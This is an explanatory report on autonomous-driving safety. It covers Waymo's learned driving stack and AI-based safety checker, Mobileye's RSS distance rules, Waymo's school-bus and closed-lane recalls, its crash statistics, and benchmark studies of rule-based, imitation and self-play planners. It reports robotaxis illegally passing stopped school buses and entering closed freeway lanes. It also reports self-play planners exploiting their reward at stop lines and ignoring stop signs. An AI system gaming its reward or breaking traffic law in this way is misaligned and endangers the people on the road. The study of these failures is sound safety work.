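Waymo used to run many specialised models, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for recognising when a light turns green. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that the company gradually moved to fewer, larger ones. In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), senior engineering executive Srikanth Thirumalai calls the older style "modular spaghetti" that becomes unmaintainable at scale. Urmson makes nearly the same complaint about end-to-end systems and their patches. Either design probably becomes hard to maintain if engineers keep adding special cases.

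Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a company post from December 2025, describes the newer design. An encoder combines camera, lidar and radar readings over time into a list of objects and a set of learned vectors. A vision-language model that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle ahead is on fire but the lane beside it is clear, the encoder's output might suggest that the road is open, while the vision-language model can signal that the car should turn around. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate trajectories.

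Waymo has good reason not to rely on the vision-language model alone. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that such models can respond slowly and unpredictably, misjudge where objects are, or report objects that don't exist.

Waymo trains all these parts together, but the model also outputs objects and road features that people and other software can read. The decoder also receives learned vectors, as UniAD's planner does. The full models are too large for a car, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to imitate them. A student could lose a rare skill that the original had, so the students need to be tested too.

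### The simulator and the critic

Waymo's simulator runs in closed loop. It can store a scene as a compact description of objects and roads, so large numbers of tests take little compute, and a generative model can turn that description into camera and lidar data. Engineers can change the weather or the time of day with a text prompt. In February 2026 Waymo added its Genie-based world model, which can simulate rare events such as a tornado. Waymo does not report in either post how closely driving in the simulator matches driving on the road.

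Another model, the Critic, reviews driving on the road and in simulation. It flags anything from a traffic violation to uncomfortable braking. Waymo then generates a better alternative for the flagged event, trains the driver on it and tests the new version in the simulator, where the Critic checks the fix.

Thirumalai writes that without a good Critic, the driver risks "grading its own homework". But according to the December post, the driver, the simulator and the Critic all come from the same foundation model. If that model has learned too little about the folding stop arm on a school bus, for example, the driver may ignore the arm, the simulator may draw it badly and the Critic may overlook the violation. Crash reports, police citations and complaints from the public don't depend on the model, so they are a valuable check on all three.

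### An AI-based checker and the meaning of "independent"

Waymo uses a safety layer to address the black-box problem. Thirumalai describes the layer as both "independent" and "AI-based". It checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. Reinforcement learning and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI" help it check the trajectories.

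Those descriptions are hard to reconcile. Checking that a car can brake hard enough takes only arithmetic. Deciding whether an officer's wave overrides a red light may well need a learned model. If it does, the check is only as reliable as that model, and nobody can prove that the model will give the right answer. Waymo does not specify which of its checks are fixed formulas and which are learned.

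"Independent" could mean only that the layer runs as separate software. The claim would be stronger if Waymo had trained the layer on different data, and stronger still if the layer built its own description of the scene from the sensors. The December post suggests that the layer does not build that description entirely on its own. The decoder that generates the trajectories also produces "signals for trajectory validation", and the post presents the encoder's readable objects as part of what makes validation possible. If the encoder misses a stalled truck, both the planned trajectory and the safety check may fail to account for it.

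Such shared errors matter more than they seem to. Let p be the rate at which the driver proposes dangerous plans, c the share that come from errors the checker has too, and q the share of the remaining plans that the checker wrongly passes. Then

dangerous plans that get through = p·(c + (1 − c)·q)

Suppose the driver proposes a dangerous plan once every 10,000 miles, and the checker misses one in 1,000 of those it could catch:

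| Share of dangerous plans caused by a shared error | Dangerous plans that get through |
|---|---|
| None | One per 10 million miles |
| 1% | One per 910,000 miles |
| 10% | One per 99,000 miles |

If 1% of errors are common to the learned driver and the checker, even a checker with perfect rules would let through one dangerous plan every million miles. Waymo would then gain far more from giving the checker its own view of the road than from improving its rules.

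### Mobileye's safe following distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out Mobileye's rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). No car can be guaranteed never to crash. For example, a car surrounded by other vehicles on a busy highway cannot escape if one of them swerves into it. RSS therefore aims for a car that never *causes* a crash and that can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others.

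Mobileye bases its Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model on the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The model has five rules. A car must not hit the vehicle in front, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must take care where it cannot see far, and it must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. The rules apply to a car's behaviour however its software works, so engineers can use them to check a neural network.

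For the rule about the vehicle in front, the smallest safe gap is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. The terms are:

- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ, the time the rear car takes to respond
- a, the most it might accelerate during that time
- b_min, the braking that the rear car will at least apply afterwards
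- b_max, the hardest braking the front car might apply.

In this example, one car follows another, both at 30 metres per second (67 mph). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and brakes at 4, while the front car brakes at up to 8. In the worst case, the rear car is speeding up when the front car brakes as hard as it can. The rear car covers 15.25 metres before responding, reaches 31 metres per second, and needs another 120.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 56.3 metres. The safe gap is therefore 15.25 + 120.1 − 56.3, or about 79 metres.

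RSS also defines what the rear car must do when the gap becomes too small. During the response time, it may accelerate at no more than a. After that, it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If it has stopped, it must not set off while the gap is unsafe. A safety layer can enforce these rules by rejecting any trajectory that brakes too late or too gently.

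### What Mobileye proved

The proof works by induction, like Aurora's reasoning about staying on the roadway. Suppose the gap is safe now. The cars cannot collide unless the gap first becomes unsafe. At the moment it does, the gap is exactly d, which is defined to be enough for the rear car to stop behind the front one if it responds as required. Either the gap becomes safe again or the rear car stops, without a collision in either case. The same argument then applies from that point, for as long as the cars keep driving.

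With many vehicles around, the software calculates a limit on its own car's acceleration for each one and obeys the strictest. This takes little computation, but it works only because Mobileye wrote the RSS rules so that they don't conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another vehicle approached quickly from behind, that could contradict the requirement to brake for the car in front, and the software would have to consider all the vehicles together.

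Mobileye wrote its proof in ordinary mathematics. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objected that the rules were not in formal logic, so nobody could derive their consequences mechanically. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) put the rules for motion along a lane into formal logic. It then proved that cars obeying the resulting model never collide, using KeYmaera X, a program for proving statements about physical systems under computer control. The same project converted the model into Python code by steps that preserve the proof, and ran it in simulation with monitors that report when the simulated cars depart from the model.

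This is a proof in the strict sense, and neither Aurora nor Waabi has published one for its trucks. It holds only if the software has the right gap and speeds, the rear car responds within half a second and brakes at 4 or more, and the front car neither brakes harder than 8 nor reverses. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also show that there would be no crashes if every road user kept to the assumptions and responded as the rules require, though no real road meets that condition.

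The answer depends heavily on the assumed values:

| Change to the example | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| No change | 79 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 | 39 m |
| Rear car takes 1 second to respond | 103 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 | 90 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 135 m |

### Caution and faulty perception

The car takes 2.6 seconds to cover a gap of 79 metres, and many drivers leave less than two seconds. In heavy traffic, other drivers will keep moving into the gap, and the car will have to drop back each time. If every car kept a 79-metre gap, a lane would carry about 1,300 cars an hour, compared with about 2,200 at 45 metres.

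Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise that assuming a higher value for the front car's braking is safer but makes the driving more timid, and that assuming any car might stop instantly would make normal traffic impossible. They want regulators to set the values, which could differ for wet or icy roads and for robotic and human drivers. That seems right, because the choice depends partly on how much risk and delay the public will accept. But two cars using different values could both obey RSS and differ greatly in safety.

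A checker that rejects too many plans is also a hazard. If a car makes ten plans a second and the checker wrongly rejects one in a million, it will intervene unnecessarily about once every 28 hours of driving. Uber added the one-second delay before the Tempe crash because it feared sudden braking of this kind. The car also needs a safe fallback when the checker rejects a plan. The Simplex architecture, an established approach, pairs a complicated controller with a simple, well-tested one that takes over when necessary. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), a survey of RSS and its logic, cites this work. Waymo does not explain in its posts what its cars do after the safety layer rejects a plan.

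Faulty perception is a more serious objection, because it can lead the checker to approve an unsafe plan even when all its calculations are correct. Suppose the front car is 60 metres ahead, but the software estimates 85 metres. The rule requires 79, so the checker approves the plan. If the front car then brakes as hard as it can, and the rear car starts braking half a second later at the assumed 4 metres per second squared, the rear car hits the stationary front car at about 21 mph.

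Mobileye responds with redundant sensing, in which at least two subsystems should detect each object independently, so that an error in one does not stop the car from detecting it. Engineers can also test each subsystem against recordings, because other drivers' reactions affect what a sensor detects much less than they affect whether a planner succeeds. Researchers have gone further by building uncertainty into the rule itself. In the example, if the measured gap of 85 metres could be off by 25, the software should treat it as 60 and drop back.

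These replies are good but incomplete. Two subsystems with different sensors will seldom fail together by coincidence, but they may both fail for a common reason, such as heavy spray or an object missing from both training sets. The formula for shared errors also applies to them. A margin can compensate for a small error in a car's estimated position, but not for a failure to detect the car.

### Stopped school buses

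Keeping safe distances is also only part of driving, as Waymo's trouble with school buses shows. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, even if the road past it is clear.

Waymo's cars also have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. On 20 August 2025 Waymo finished a software release that changed how its cars predict what other road users intend. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, a car with the new software that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus would sometimes determine that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path. The feature had not caused this behaviour until the new prediction method triggered it.

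Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September. It detected the first known case through monitoring on 22 September, and in October its engineers identified the cause while investigating a rise in such events. They sent a fix to all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo reported 12 citations and no collisions. Readable predictions probably helped the engineers find the fault, but the simulator, the Critic and the safety layer had not stopped it from reaching public roads. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had warned in 2017 that a simulator can be accurate for one version of the driving software but not for a new one.

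It is unclear why the safety layer passed these trajectories. A path around a stopped bus can satisfy every distance rule. RSS would require care because a child might step out from behind the bus, but it would not necessarily require the car to stay stopped. That requirement needs an explicit rule about school buses. Waymo says its layer checks traffic laws, but the layer may have had no such rule, or it may have relied on the learned driver's output that the car had to clear the way. The fix gave staying stopped for the bus priority over not blocking it, and conflicting rules need this kind of ranking.

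The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 school bus violations by Waymo cars. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's lawyer as saying that five happened after Waymo told the district, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. Some of those cars may not yet have had the fix, since Waymo did not finish installing it on all its cars until 17 November. The district asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company refused.

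A case in January 2026 had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, reports that an empty Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past with the stop arms still out. Five human drivers passed the same bus, so the car did no worse than the traffic around it. But the safety layer did not stop the car from acting on a false answer about something its cameras could record, so a person in the loop can be another source of faulty input to a checker.

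In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. In one of the Austin violations it describes, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo has replied that it has received no citations since March, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a blog that follows such cases. The cars may have improved since then, but a violation without a police officer or a camera nearby may never lead to a citation.

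### Closed lanes and hand signals

Waymo filed two more recalls that month, and Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that they cover all 4,488 of its vehicles. One concerns cars that enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving. The other followed a collision, and *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) explains that the car had been following an officer's directions when something blocked its view of the officer. Thirumalai's August post gives an officer's hand signals as an example of what vision-language models help with. A car that recognises a signal also has to retain it once the officer is out of view.

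Waymo recalled its software after cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Later that year, three of its cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, California. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state barred Waymo from its freeways starting 11 November, and the company stopped freeway driving elsewhere too. In late November, Waymo was still working on a remedy. It reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes.

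These failures resemble the one in floodwater because in each, the car could follow a collision-free path in a place where it should not have been driving. A checker that rules out collisions is of little use in such cases unless it also has the relevant rule and correct information about the closure, the officer or the water.

### Waymo's safety data

Waymo's crash record is nevertheless the best evidence any developer has published. On its safety data page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance:

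| Crashes involving | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |

Waymo shows its own confidence intervals in charts. The intervals in the table are calculated from the crash counts, assuming that crashes occur independently and that the human rate is exact. They therefore account for chance variation but not for mistakes in the comparison.

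The human figures come from police reports and mileage data for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes. It counts all its own crashes, regardless of fault. For injury crashes, it raises the human rate because about 32% of them go unreported to the police. Without that adjustment, humans would be expected to have about 696 injury crashes, and Waymo's reduction would still be 74%.

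Other differences are harder to remove. The comparison doesn't adjust for time of day, and the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. A robotaxi is sometimes empty, so there are fewer people to injure. None of this seems likely to explain a reduction of four fifths. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re studied insurance claims over 25 million miles and still found 90% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo than for recent car models. Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag deployments was about as large as the reduction in injuries.

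Waymo doesn't compare deaths separately because it considers the mileage too small, and the three most serious crashes could include fatal ones.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an outside study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), also found fewer crashes, but the effect was smaller. The study examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. It found 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (roughly 59% to 75%, allowing for chance alone). Injury crashes were 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

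The results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where there was little data. Waymo's page gives a 90% reduction in injury crashes for San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different crashes and different years, so they don't contradict each other, but the gap between them is a reason not to rely on a single percentage. IIHS also criticised the federal reporting system because companies must report crashes but not mileage. Only Waymo volunteers its mileage, so nobody can calculate the same rates for its rivals.

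### How much of the record belongs to the safety layer

Waymo's crash record is good evidence that its whole operation is safer than average human driving on the surface streets it serves. That operation also includes lidar, radar, detailed maps, remote assistance and a choice of where and when to drive, so a crash count cannot show how much the safety layer contributes.

The types of crash are only weak evidence of whether a separate checker makes a difference. Waymo's injury crashes at junctions are 96% below the human level, while its rear-end injury crashes are only 48% below it and make up almost half of Waymo's total. Waymo's summary does not separate the rear-end crashes in which its car was in front. A rule like Mobileye's stops a car from hitting the one ahead but can do little about a driver who hits it from behind, so a well-enforced following distance might produce this pattern,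 but a good learned planner with no checker could too.

The software has also changed during those miles. Waymo (2024) was describing its foundation model by October 2024, but the company has not disclosed when each part reached the cars. In *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, Yoshida quotes Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who argues that a Waymo running on end-to-end learning would be "a completely different vehicle", and that anyone who carries over its old safety data is making "a really suspect claim". He was speaking about a switch that Waymo had not confirmed. His point is sound in principle, since even a change to one prediction method caused the school bus violations. It is somewhat weaker in practice, because nearly two thirds of the miles in the latest data were driven after the summer of 2025, when Fortune (2025) put Waymo's total at 100 million. If the newer software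 were much worse, the overall figures would probably show it by now.

Thirumalai has proposed judging rivals by results. He told Fortune that if another company matched Waymo's safety at the same scale with a different system, "that's great". This is a reasonable way to decide which cars are safe, but it doesn't settle whether a separate safety layer is necessary, which he called "non-negotiable" in his August post.

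Waymo could answer much of that question from its logs. It could publish how often the layer rejects a plan, and simulate what would have happened if the car had followed it. If the layer rejected one plan every 10,000 miles, and 2% of those plans would have led to a crash, it would prevent two crashes per million miles. That is about 540 over the whole record, or three times the number of injury crashes Waymo has had. If almost none of the rejected plans would have led to a crash, the safety record would be mostly due to the learned driver. Waymo could also use the logs to check what the layer calculated each time a car drove past a school bus.

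## Experiments comparing rule-based, simulation-trained and end-to-end planners

A crash record covers a company's whole operation, so researchers cannot use it to measure how much any one part of the design contributes. They can get closer by testing different planners on the same scenes. Before most of these experiments, two of the researchers behind Mobileye's safe-distance rules argued mathematically that end-to-end learning can need far more data than a modular design.

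### How much data each design needs

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, first consider how many examples a developer needs to test a system only as a whole. If ε is the highest failure rate the developer will accept, a system that fails twice as often produces one failure in every 1/(2ε) examples on average. With far fewer examples, the developer can't distinguish it from an acceptable system, so testing takes on the order of 1/ε examples. They expect training to take several orders of magnitude more.

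A modular developer can do better if a dangerous failure requires several things to go wrong together. Suppose a car hits the vehicle in front only if its camera and its radar both miss it. Then

P(both miss) ≤ c · P(camera misses) · P(radar misses)

where c allows for the two misses being related, and equals 1 if they are independent. Suppose the developer wants both sensors to miss no more than one car in a billion. By the 3/n rule, testing the whole system takes three billion cars without a joint miss. If c is 1.1, each sensor needs a miss rate of only three in 100,000, and about 120,000 cars without a miss by either sensor are enough to support both rates. The saving grows exponentially with the number of nearly independent failures that have to coincide.

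All of this saving depends on the assumed value of c. To check it, the developer has to measure how often the radar misses cars that the camera has missed. Showing that the radar misses at most 3.3 in 100,000 of these cars takes about 91,000 camera misses. If the camera misses three of every 100,000 cars, collecting that many misses takes about three billion cars, as many as testing the whole system requires.

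Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua therefore defend a similar assumption by arguing that vehicles in a dangerous position are close and easy to detect, and that unusual vehicles are more often beside the road than directly ahead. This argument is reasonable for ordinary traffic, but an overturned lorry is both unusual and likely to be in the way. If the radar misses 10% of the cars that the camera misses, c is above 3,000 and the joint miss rate is three per million.

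They also assume that the system almost never fails when all its modules work properly, except through bad luck such as a tyre exploding. The Tempe crash is a counterexample, because much of the trouble came from how the stages worked together.

Large models weaken the part of the argument about training. A network pretrained on other images of lorries needs fewer driving recordings to learn to recognise them, and networks like UniAD train on labelled intermediate outputs as well as on driving. The part about testing still holds, because a black box needs about 1/ε test examples however it was trained.

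Newer theory also suggests a smaller gap in some settings where a model reaches an answer by applying the same rule T times, as a language model does when it writes out its reasoning. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that the number of training examples needn't grow with T if the examples include the intermediate steps. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) sets out a result that, with only final answers, the number can grow in proportion to T, which is a large increase for a long chain of steps but not an exponential one.

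Learning end to end can even be easier than learning the intermediate steps. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a case in which the steps are hard to learn but the final answer is always the same, so a model can learn the answer without any examples. Similarly, a car can learn to stop for any large object in its lane without learning to distinguish a fridge from a mattress. None of these theorems gives a figure for driving, so the planners have to be compared experimentally.

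### A rule-based planner on nuPlan

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared planners on nuPlan, a public benchmark built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Each test is a 15-second simulation. The planner receives a detailed map and the true positions of other road users, so perception errors don't affect the results. An open-loop score measures how closely the plan matches the human driver's path over eight seconds. Two closed-loop scores measure safety, progress and comfort, one with traffic that reacts to the car and one with traffic that replays its recorded movements.

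Their starting point was the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following formula from 2000:

acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

Here a is the maximum acceleration, v the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s\* the gap it tries to keep. The exponent δ controls how the acceleration tapers off near the target speed. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second with a target speed of 15, a is 1 metre per second squared, δ is 4 and s\* is 15 metres. The car accelerates at 0.55 metres per second squared if the gap is 30 metres, and slows at 0.2 metres per second squared if the gap is 15 metres.

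Their planner PDM-Closed, which has no learned components, runs this formula at five target speeds and three positions across the lane, giving 15 candidate paths. It simulates each candidate for four seconds, assuming that all other road users keep their current speed and direction, and picks the one with the best score for traffic rules, progress and comfort. If the simulation predicts that the chosen path will lead to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop.

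They also trained PDM-Open, a small network that receives only the centreline of the lane and the car's own recent motion, so it has no information about other road users.

| Planner | Type | Closed loop, reactive traffic | Open loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92 | 42 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Rules | 77 | 38 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 72 | 64 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 55 | 83 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 54 | 86 |
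| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 82 |

The planner with the best open-loop score could not have detected a stopped car ahead. In closed-loop tests its small errors built up, and in one example it drifted off the road. The Intelligent Driver Model stayed on the road in the same scene but lost open-loop points because it chose a different lane from the human driver.

The 2023 nuPlan challenge ranked teams by the average of the three scores, so Dauner and colleagues combined their two planners. The combined version follows PDM-Closed for the first two seconds, and a network adjusts only the later part of the path. nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds, so the network has no effect on the driving, but it doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84. An early version beat 24 other teams with an average of 90, and the runner-up averaged 87. Without the network, the average would have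 been about 76. Letting the network adjust the whole path lowered the closed-loop score from 92 to 58.

This is good evidence that simple rules can beat planners trained by imitation, at least in ordinary driving. But PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, and Dauner and colleagues designed its scoring to resemble nuPlan's. They also point out that the simulated traffic was unrealistic, since the replayed vehicles did not react to the self-driving car and the reactive ones drove too passively.

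### UniAD and open-loop scores without cameras

nuPlan leaves out perception, where joint training should help most. Hu and colleagues designed UniAD to test whether detection, mapping and forecasting improve the plan when all the parts train together. The parts pass learned vectors to each other instead of boxes, so an uncertain detection can carry more information forward and an early mistake does less damage. Hu and colleagues trained the tracking and mapping parts first, then the whole network, and reported better results than earlier systems on every task.

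*UniTeD* (2026) describes a more recent network and isolates the effect of joint training more directly. With the same type of planner, training perception and planning together instead of separately raised the network's driving score by 2.8 points. This supports Tesla's argument about information lost between stages, though the gain is modest.

UniAD's original planning results were weaker evidence because, as *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) points out, its developers had tested it only in open loop. They used nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded driving. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, trained a small network called Ego-MLP on the same data without any camera images. Its only inputs were the car's speed, acceleration, yaw angle and a driving command such as "turn left".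 They compared it with UniAD and a similar network called VAD, both in versions whose planners also received the car's own motion:

| Planner | Uses cameras | Average distance from human path | Collisions | Paths crossing the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Ego-MLP | No | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight ahead at current speed | No | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

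Ego-MLP did about as well as networks with several cameras on the two usual measures, distance and collisions. Part of the reason is that 74% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead. The car's motion also reflects the human driver's response to the scene. A car travelling at 10 metres per second and braking steadily at 2 metres per second squared will travel 21 metres in the next three seconds. A network can predict this with simple arithmetic, without detecting what the driver is braking for.

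Li and colleagues added the last column, and on that measure the cameras did help. The measure also exposed a fault in the final step of UniAD's planner. This step pushes the path away from occupied cells, but the objective it minimises has no term for the edge of the road. In the released version of UniAD, the step cut collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the share of paths crossing the road edge from 1.7% to 7.8%.

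They then corrupted VAD's images. Artificial rain reduced its mapping score from 47 to 13, but its average path error rose only from 0.37 to 0.45 metres and its collision rate fell slightly. With blank images, mapping and detection failed completely, yet the path error was only 0.46 metres. Halving the speed given to the network, by contrast, raised the error to 3.19 metres. An open-loop score in rain can therefore be a poor measure of whether the software could drive in rain.

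### Self-play without human driving data

Self-play uses no recorded driving, so it avoids the weaknesses of that data. Copies of one network control all the road users in a simulator and learn by reinforcement from the results. The other road users therefore also drive better as the network improves.

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used this method at Apple on a very large scale. Their simulator, Gigaflow, placed up to 150 road users at a time on altered versions of eight maps totalling 136 kilometres of road. Each road user was rewarded for reaching random destinations and penalised for collisions, running red lights and harsh manoeuvres. The researchers varied the weights on these rewards, so some drivers were cautious, others ran red lights and a few drove against the traffic. The network did not receive the other drivers' weights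 or destinations, so it had to learn to cope with every kind of driver.

A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres (about a billion miles) and took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the stated cost of under $5 per million kilometres, the run cost less than $8,000. Most simulated driving is routine and the network learns little from it, so training discarded up to 80% of the driving and concentrated on moments when an action turned out noticeably better or worse than the network had predicted. Some skills still developed late, and the cars merged reliably from several blocked highway lanes into one only after about 90 million kilometres.

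Without further training, the network beat the best specialised planner on each of three benchmarks: nuPlan, CARLA (a simulator with hand-designed hazards) and Waymax, which uses Waymo's recordings. The network was trained on variants of synthetic CARLA maps, so nuPlan and Waymax are better tests of how it drives on new roads.

The planner had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios and 187 in 44,097 Waymax scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed them all and blamed their planner for none of the nuPlan collisions and five of the Waymax ones. In many of the others, the car already overlapped with another road user, often a pedestrian, when the scene began, or a simulated driver swerved into it. The researchers made these judgements themselves, but they also released videos of the failures.

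In the nuPlan challenge, planners trained by open-loop imitation had lost to simple rules, but this result shows that a learned planner trained in closed-loop simulation can beat them. However, the network received the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby road users, along with lanes and traffic lights, rather than camera images or lidar readings. It is in effect the planning stage of a modular system, so its success supports training in simulation but not end-to-end learning.

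Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that all their tests took place in simulation. Their figure of more than three million kilometres between incidents comes from traffic made up of copies of the network, all set to drive safely, so it can't be compared with a human crash rate.

A planner that practises only with copies of itself can also learn habits that people don't share. For example, two copies might learn that the faster car goes first through a narrow gap, while a human driver expects the nearer car to go first. *SPACeR* (2025) describes such divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads.

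*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), which builds on Gigaflow, describes planners that learned by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the researchers hope to use them. In purpose-built tests, the planners almost always turned from the correct lane and got through junctions without collisions. But they fell short of Gigaflow's results on CARLA and Waymax. They ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. A written rule like Aurora's could make a planner stop at every sign it detects. The reliance on other drivers is harder to fix because it depends on how people behave.

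### Self-play with camera images

Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, extended self-play to a network that works from images. Running a large image network for billions of steps would cost too much, so they split the training into stages:

1. A small "teacher" network learns by self-play from object positions, much as in Gigaflow.
2. A larger "student" network controls all the vehicles in a simulator that draws simple pictures, with boxes for road users, strips for lanes and small spheres for traffic lights.
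3. At each moment, the teacher works out what it would do from the student's position, and the student learns to copy that.
4. The researchers freeze the student's planner and retrain its perception so that real camera images produce the same internal features as the simple pictures.

The student must drive during training so that it learns to recover from its own mistakes. Drew Bagnell, later of Aurora, and two colleagues developed this method, called DAgger, in earlier work.

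Rowe and colleagues tested the result in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that rebuilds recorded scenes with realistic images. These were the standings in June 2026:

| Network | Learned from human paths | Route completed | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR, self-play | No | 50.1% | 38.5 |
| DrivoR, human paths and extra recovery data | Yes | 46.4% | 38.1 |
| DrivoR, human paths | Yes | 49.8% | 35.7 |
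| UniAD | Yes | 45.9% | 32.7 |
| LTF | Yes | 38.9% | 23.7 |
| VAD | Yes | 31.4% | 13.4 |

VAD came slightly closer than UniAD to the human path in the open-loop table, but its score here is less than half of UniAD's. The gap between the top two planners is too small to matter, and even the top planner completed only about half of its route on average.

The ranking also depends on the benchmark. On NAVSIM-v2, which tests recovery from shifted positions but is not fully closed-loop, DrivoR with extra recovery data scored 54.7 and the self-play version scored 50.1. Rowe and colleagues point out that the selection of the extra data favoured paths that score well on that benchmark.

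The most informative experiment used a simpler version of DrivoR and varied only the training in the box-world simulator. The HUGSIM score was 18.6 when the network copied the teacher but did no driving, 30.1 when it drove one car, and 33.2 when it drove all the cars. Most of the gain therefore came from closed-loop practice, and a smaller part came from self-play.

In HUGSIM's most extreme scenes, the full DrivoR trained on human paths scored 32.5, while the self-play version scored 21.6. According to Rowe and colleagues, the human-trained version tended to drive fast and escape from aggressive vehicles, while the self-play version gave way and got stuck. Over the whole test, the human-trained version's collision speed averaged 5.3 metres per second, compared with 2.0 for the self-play version, a difference the driving score doesn't fully reflect.

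### The copycat problem and a small open policy

Imitation learning remains common, partly because it needs no reward or simulator. In November 2026, KE:SAI released a camera-only driving network with 68 million parameters that outscored Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator. The network learned only by imitation, in less than a day on eight graphics processors. It used about 1,800 hours of public data, compared with 80,000 hours for Alpamayo 1.

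KE:SAI designed the training largely around the copycat problem, in which a network learns to continue the car's present motion instead of responding to the scene. Suppose a recording at ten frames per second shows a driver taking four seconds to stop behind another car. A network that extrapolates the car's motion gets the first few frames wrong. Once the car is slowing, the network correctly predicts that it will keep slowing, so it does well on most of the 40 frames. When the network itself drives, no one else starts the braking, so it keeps its speed until too late. The same problem could leave a stopped car sitting at a green light.

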